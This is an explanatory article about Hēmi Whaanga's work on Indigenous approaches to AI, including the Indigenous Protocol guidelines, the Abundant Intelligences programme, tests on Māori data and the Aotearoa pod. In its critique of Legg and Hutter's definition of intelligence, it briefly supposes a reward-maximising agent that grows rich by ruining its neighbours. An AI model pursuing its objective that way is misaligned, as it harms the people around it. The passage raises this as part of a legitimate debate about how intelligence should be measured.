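Relationality is the least familiar of these to most engineers. Many Indigenous peoples count animals, plants, rocks and winds among their relations and have protocols for dealing with them. Workshop participants discussed whether AI should be counted among these relations too. Anishinaabe participants proposed the *skabe*, a respected helper at ceremonies, as a model for AI that is neither slave nor tyrant. Brown and colleagues warn that people who think of AI only as a useful tool will at best pass on their own prejudices to it, and at worst treat it as an enslaver treats the enslaved.

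They do not settle whether a machine can be wronged, and the guideline does not require an answer, since each community decides AI's status for itself. Ātea's advisers faced the same decision in Māori terms when they asked about wairua and mauri. Under the other half of the guideline, developers should design AI systems that understand how humans and nonhumans are related. This is harder to apply because the guideline includes no way to tell whether a system does.

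Programmers call the layers of hardware and software that a system runs on its stack. The guideline's extended stack adds culture as the foundation, because people's assumptions affect everything they build on top. It also includes the minerals and energy that go into a computer and what happens to them when somebody throws it away. Brown and colleagues complain that writers on AI ethics usually treat these materials as if they did not matter.

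They set "do-no-harm" as the core ethic for the whole stack. Taken strictly, that would rule out nearly every computer now on sale. Ātea itself needed cloud computing and virtual-reality headsets, and a small research team has little say over where the metals in this equipment come from. In practice, the guideline is more useful as a list of things to find out than as a standard for a project to meet. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, used it this way at the workshops when she took the steps for building a sweat lodge and worked out which questions a maker of computer hardware should ask at each one.

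The guideline on data sovereignty is closest to Whaanga's earlier work. Under it, communities control how anyone solicits, collects, analyses and uses their data. They decide what to share, what to protect and who holds the rights. This is stricter than the 2017 scheme Whaanga co-wrote, under which Māori control depended on how sensitive or valued the data was. The guideline also calls for rethinking "ownership" and "property", which come from non-Indigenous law. The Jones family had relied on such law to keep its authority over the collection.

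AI makes this kind of control harder because a developer cannot easily remove one family's recordings from a model already trained on them, whereas a library can take down a page when a family asks. The guideline presumably covers training a model, since it covers using data, but it includes no remedy for a community that later changes its mind. Much therefore depends on the habits of the people who handle the data. Whaanga and colleagues report that the Māori members of Ātea at first had to keep reminding the others about access and control, but by the end the whole team raised these points. This is the project leader's own account, though it is specific enough to be credible.

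The seven guidelines look much like the declarations that Whaanga had criticised. Brown and colleagues say they avoided the words "declaration" and "manifesto" because they see the guidelines as the beginning of a larger conversation. They expect communities to change them, and hope non-Indigenous developers will use them to start talking with a community, not as a substitute for talking. This fits the group's view that there is no single Indigenous perspective on AI. It also means that if a company adopts the guidelines, no one can hold it to them.

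One group at the second workshop tried to work this way. In five days, Moses and four colleagues from other Indigenous nations built a prototype app, Hua Ki‘i, that recognises objects and gives their names in Hawaiian. They involved Hawaiian language experts from the start, and found that the ready-made software they used was designed around non-Indigenous ways of using language. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group traces Abundant Intelligences, the much longer programme that Whaanga now co-directs, back to these workshops.

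## Massey University and the Abundant Intelligences programme

Whaanga moved from Waikato to Massey University in Palmerston North some time between October 2016, when he was still a senior research fellow at Waikato, and June 2024, by which time Massey was hosting a government grant for his work. His public profiles give no date for the move.

Whaanga became head of Te Pūtahi-a-Toi between September 2021 and November 2024. Te Ao Māori News' *Mātāmua to head Massey mātauranga Māori graduate programme* (2021) names Margaret Forster as acting head at the earlier date, and DASSH's *Professor Hēmi Whaanga* lists Whaanga as head of school by the later one. Massey University still listed him as head in August 2026.

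He leads the school's astronomy research with Rangi Mātāmua and Pauline Harris, according to Massey University's *Te Pūtahi-a-Toi Māori Knowledge research*. The school's other research areas include immersive technology, digital repositories and the ethics of digitisation, which were his subjects at Waikato.

### A six-year programme

Whaanga directs Abundant Intelligences with Jason Edward Lewis, who had organised the 2019 workshops. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues for a 2024 symposium on electronic art, lists 48 co-investigators and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes, along with eight community organisations. Most of the team are Indigenous. The others include Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

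The main grant, from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund, is worth almost C$23 million. In their February 2025 report, Whaanga and colleagues give the amount as 26 million dollars without naming a currency, which roughly matches if the figure is in New Zealand dollars. A second Canadian grant adds 3 million dollars. Whaanga and colleagues date both awards to 2024 but also write that the programme was already in its second year, so it should run until 2029 or early 2030.

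New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) is paying a further NZ$1 million so that New Zealanders can take part. Massey hosts this funding under a contract that runs from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2028, according to MBIE's *Catalyst*.

The researchers work in local groups called pods, each attached to a media or technology laboratory and to nearby Indigenous communities. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) describe four pods and hope for at least six.

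| Pod | Home | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | Lethbridge and Western universities, Canada | AI that draws on stories, songs and poetry to understand the world |
| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu | Tools for looking after soil, using Hawaiian knowledge and soil science |
| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North | AI for Māori language, culture, kinship and wellbeing |
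| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York | Lakota art and song, and AI that works with a person's dreams |

All the pods share three "axes" of work. On the Integrations axis, AI researchers and knowledge holders look for ways to combine what they know. This is slow because much Indigenous knowledge is in dances, songs and stories rather than texts. On the Imaginaries axis, communities imagine the futures they want with AI and turn them into speculative designs. On the Intelligences axis, the teams build prototypes and work on technical problems that also interest mainstream researchers.

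### An argument about knowledge

The 2024 article, printed in 2025, is also the fullest statement of why the programme exists. Lewis, Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez, a researcher at Concordia, think AI has an epistemology problem rather than an ethics problem. Epistemology is the theory of what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it.

On their account, biased systems result from engineers' assumptions as well as from carelessness. Engineers make these assumptions because they favour the kinds of thinking that computers handle easily, such as pursuing a fixed goal. They picture the user as an individual who puts her own wellbeing first, treat culture as a side effect, and assume that they can separate a text from its context. An ethics review at the end of a project would not remove these assumptions.

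Lewis and colleagues find definitions of intelligence narrow in the same way. They quote one from 2016, in which an intelligent thing functions "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". They argue that nobody can say what is appropriate without understanding the environment, including the culture of the people who live there.

Lewis and colleagues give most space to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They like the idea that intelligence depends on how an agent and its environment interact. But Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as something that one self-contained agent has. On the relational view, an agent enters an existing web of people, land, language and institutions, and intelligence belongs to the whole web.

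The eel sayings Whaanga had studied at Waikato fit this view, although he and his co-authors do not use them. A fisher who seems clever for setting an eel-pot at the right moment depends on the river, the rain and generations of people who watched both and passed on what they saw.

The objection to Legg and Hutter is partly right. The mathematical version of their definition adds up the rewards an agent would earn across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Some of those environments contain other agents, so the definition does not leave out relations. But it counts only one agent's rewards and treats what earns a reward as given. If making money earned rewards, an agent that got rich by ruining its neighbours would score well.

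Anyone who thinks intelligence includes sustaining a community has good reason to want a different measure. Legg and Hutter could reply that such a measure would mix ability with goodness, and that people who worry about capable systems with bad goals need to distinguish the two. Lewis and colleagues do not consider this reply.

They also object to the definition's source. Legg and Hutter drew on a statement that Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which lists mental abilities such as reasoning and planning and then claims that racial groups differ in average IQ. Gottfredson had asked 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 did. Twenty of the signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which paid for studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior.

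This history matters because people have long used intelligence tests to justify ranking other people, but it is the weaker objection. Legg and Hutter surveyed many definitions, wrote that they did not entirely agree with Gottfredson's, and settled on one that mentions neither race nor IQ. Lewis and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this definition "relies heavily" on her framework.

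### Why build AI at all?

Some critics who share these worries would prefer less computing, citing the energy that large models use and the colonial structures behind the industry. Lewis and colleagues reply that both sides want fairer and more sustainable technology, but that staying out of AI would leave it to the people who already control it. They also refuse to treat AI as a single thing that a community must accept or reject.

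That is a good reason for Indigenous communities to have their own AI researchers. It does not resolve the complaint about energy, because computers use power no matter who runs them, and Lewis and colleagues set no limit on how much energy their own systems may use.

They say the biggest risk is that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may prove too difficult, or may not change AI in the ways they think necessary. The communities may also find it hard to keep working together across such distances and differences. Many are wary of sharing knowledge with universities and companies, which have often taken it and given nothing back. To reduce that risk, the programme plans agreements that let communities keep their rights and share decisions about how their knowledge is used.

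Lewis and colleagues expect the programme to produce a network of researchers, more Indigenous people with training in AI, and new ways of handling data, even if its main idea fails. These benefits could come about whether or not the theory of knowledge is right. Lewis and colleagues do not say what result would convince them that the gap is too wide.

### Different systems or different aims

If intelligence lies in relations, an AI system built on that idea ought to work differently from other systems. Lewis and colleagues come closest to describing such a system when they discuss multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact. They plan agents that pursue goals reached by consensus and learn by observing how others behave, which could change what the software tries to achieve at each step. But engineers outside the programme also build cooperating agents, and the article does not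 describe a design in enough detail to compare with theirs.

In other parts of the programme, the difference is mostly in purpose. The Hawaiian pod, for example, objects that existing farming software is designed for productivity, and wants tools that help people and soil sustain each other. Software could recommend different crops for that reason and still use the same algorithms. The programme's first research question is about how to adapt existing methods to Indigenous knowledge.

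The method requires researchers to listen to a community, imagine a system with it, and then "formalize" its knowledge, which means putting it into a structure that a machine can read. This last step is difficult because it could force experience into binary terms, which Lewis and colleagues partly blame for the poverty of current AI. They hope to avoid this by working closely with knowledge holders, who would also test and criticise the prototypes. So far the argument has led to different aims for AI and different people to judge it, but the different technology is still only planned.

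Lewis and colleagues wrote that the work was urgent because AI was "still in early developmental stages". That is no longer true at the end of 2026. People all over the world use systems built on the foundations that Lewis and colleagues criticise, and those systems have become far more capable without a new theory of knowledge. This counts against the claim that such foundations are too weak to support intelligence, at least where intelligence means solving problems. It does not weaken their complaint about whose purposes AI serves, but they are now trying to change an established technology instead of shaping a new one.

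### Tests on Māori data

Whaanga was also testing AI on Māori data for Tikanga in Technology, a University of Waikato project. He ran its Indigenous AI strand with Petera Hudson and Tiriana Anderson, and the three wrote the February 2025 report. They say they tested current AI modelling for precision, processing time and usable outcomes.

Those are sensible things to measure, but the three do not name the models or give any scores. They mention kinds of data, such as audio, text, images and inherited stories, but do not identify the datasets they tested. Readers therefore cannot tell which models worked or what made an outcome usable.

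They are more definite about speech, which the Ātea project had worked on. They write that software now transcribes spoken te reo so accurately that it is the cheapest way to turn recordings into text, and that artificial voices are lifelike enough for people to use them for help with pronunciation. Both claims are plausible, but they again give no error rates.

The firmest results are about storage and access. The researchers returned more than 1,000 audio files to Maniapoto, the iwi of Pei Jones, and built a prototype repository for them. They also made an app that speeds up describing each item. They worked with the HathiTrust Research Center in the United States to look at adapting a secure system for analysing restricted texts to handle sound and images as well.

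They also tried holding wānanga in person, by video call, and with three kinds of virtual reality. Some visitors to the virtual meeting house at Bluff felt uncomfortable when they noticed that their digital bodies were wearing shoes, which people take off before entering a real meeting house. Others wondered whether they should have gone through a welcome ceremony first. Whoever designed the digital bodies probably never thought of the shoes as a cultural choice, which illustrates the argument about hidden assumptions better than most of the examples in the 2024 article.

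Laurie Lloyd-Jones then made a virtual welcome ceremony for a master's thesis at the University of Otago, with Whaanga as a supervisor. Lloyd-Jones has since started a doctorate at Massey on moving between real and virtual settings, with AI creating the backgrounds.

### Hudson's doctorate

Whaanga was chief supervisor of Hudson's doctoral thesis, which Hudson completed at Massey in November 2024 with funding from Tikanga in Technology. Hudson wanted to know which parts of mātauranga and tikanga his extended family, from the Whakatōhea iwi, would want in future AI systems. Members of the family live in Australia and Europe as well as Aotearoa, and many find it hard to stay connected to one another and to their tribal lands. Hudson held online wānanga with them and interviewed Māori experts.

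The family identified 21 elements, which Hudson grouped under five factors: integrity, vision, comfort, connections and change. He called the result the Nukutere model and intended it to inform an algorithm that would support Māori wellbeing.

It is clear whose values these are, unlike those in most statements of AI principles. But the model is far from being an algorithm. A programmer who wanted to build in "connections" would still have to decide what to count, perhaps how often relatives talk or how much they learn about their ancestors, and these two measures could lead to quite different software. Hudson is now a postdoctoral fellow in Whaanga's school, so he may be able to develop the model further.

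Whaanga also examined two related doctorates in 2024. Kevin Shedlock's was about an Indigenous procedure for building information technology, and Te Rina Warren's was about what the internet means for tikanga.

### The Aotearoa pod

Shedlock also co-leads the Aotearoa pod, Hiringa Te Mahara. Massey hosts the pod with Indigenous Design & Innovation Aotearoa, a Wellington design organisation, and Te Hiku Media supports it. The other leaders include Linda Tuhiwai Smith, known for her writing on Indigenous research methods; the designer Johnson Witehira; the neuroscientist Melanie Cheung; and Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media. Mātāmua and Sir Pou Temara joined as experts in Māori knowledge and ceremony.

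The pod set out to design AI "through a Māori lens". Whaanga and colleagues planned to hold wānanga at marae around the country and use the discussions to decide how the systems should work. They also wanted ways to assess AI tools that incorporate an Indigenous view of the world. Their long-term aim is AI that treats language, health, genealogy and relationships as parts of a whole, whereas most datasets separate them.

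The best-documented result is the whole programme's first face-to-face annual meeting, which the pod hosted in November 2024. Over roughly ten days, about 60 people travelled from Waitangi in the north to Bluff in the south, meeting iwi, students and local communities on the way. At Waipapa marae in Kāwhia, Whaanga chaired three panels for audiences of about 90, including one on whether people should use AI at all.

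Tiriana Anderson had already spoken about AI to much larger audiences at six *poukai*, gatherings of the Māori King movement, in March 2024. Five of them drew more than 500 people each. The talks reached many of the people the project hopes to serve before it had built anything.

The pod does not appear to have published a working AI system or the results of testing one. In August 2026 Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, the Māori tertiary institution in Whakatāne where Smith and Temara worked, still listed only one activity for the project, a public event during the 2024 gathering. The pod's New Zealand funding runs until May 2028, but more than half of the contract period had passed by late 2026.

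In February 2025, Whaanga was discussing a proposed AI major in Massey's computer science degree. *Envisioning Aotearoa New Zealand's future through emerging technologies*, a set of his slides from 2025 or later, covers Māori tourism, which contributed $1.2 billion to the economy in 2023.

Temara, one of the pod's leaders, died in November 2026 at the age of 78. According to News Wire's *Sir Pou Temara, Māori language scholar and Waitangi Tribunal member, dies* (2026), he was professor of Māori philosophy at Awanuiārangi and had joined the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, in 2008. Husband's tribute for Māori radio, *Professor Wiremu Doherty* (2026), notes that he also belonged to the Tekau mā Rua, a council that advises the Māori monarch.

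In early 2025 Whaanga and his team were still finishing guidelines on how later generations could safely handle knowledge in digital form. He based his three karakia for the work on the phrase *haere pai atu, hoki pai mai*, "go safely and return safely". The team had also discussed making a digital double of him. Now that he has died, anyone who wants to make one will have to ask his family.
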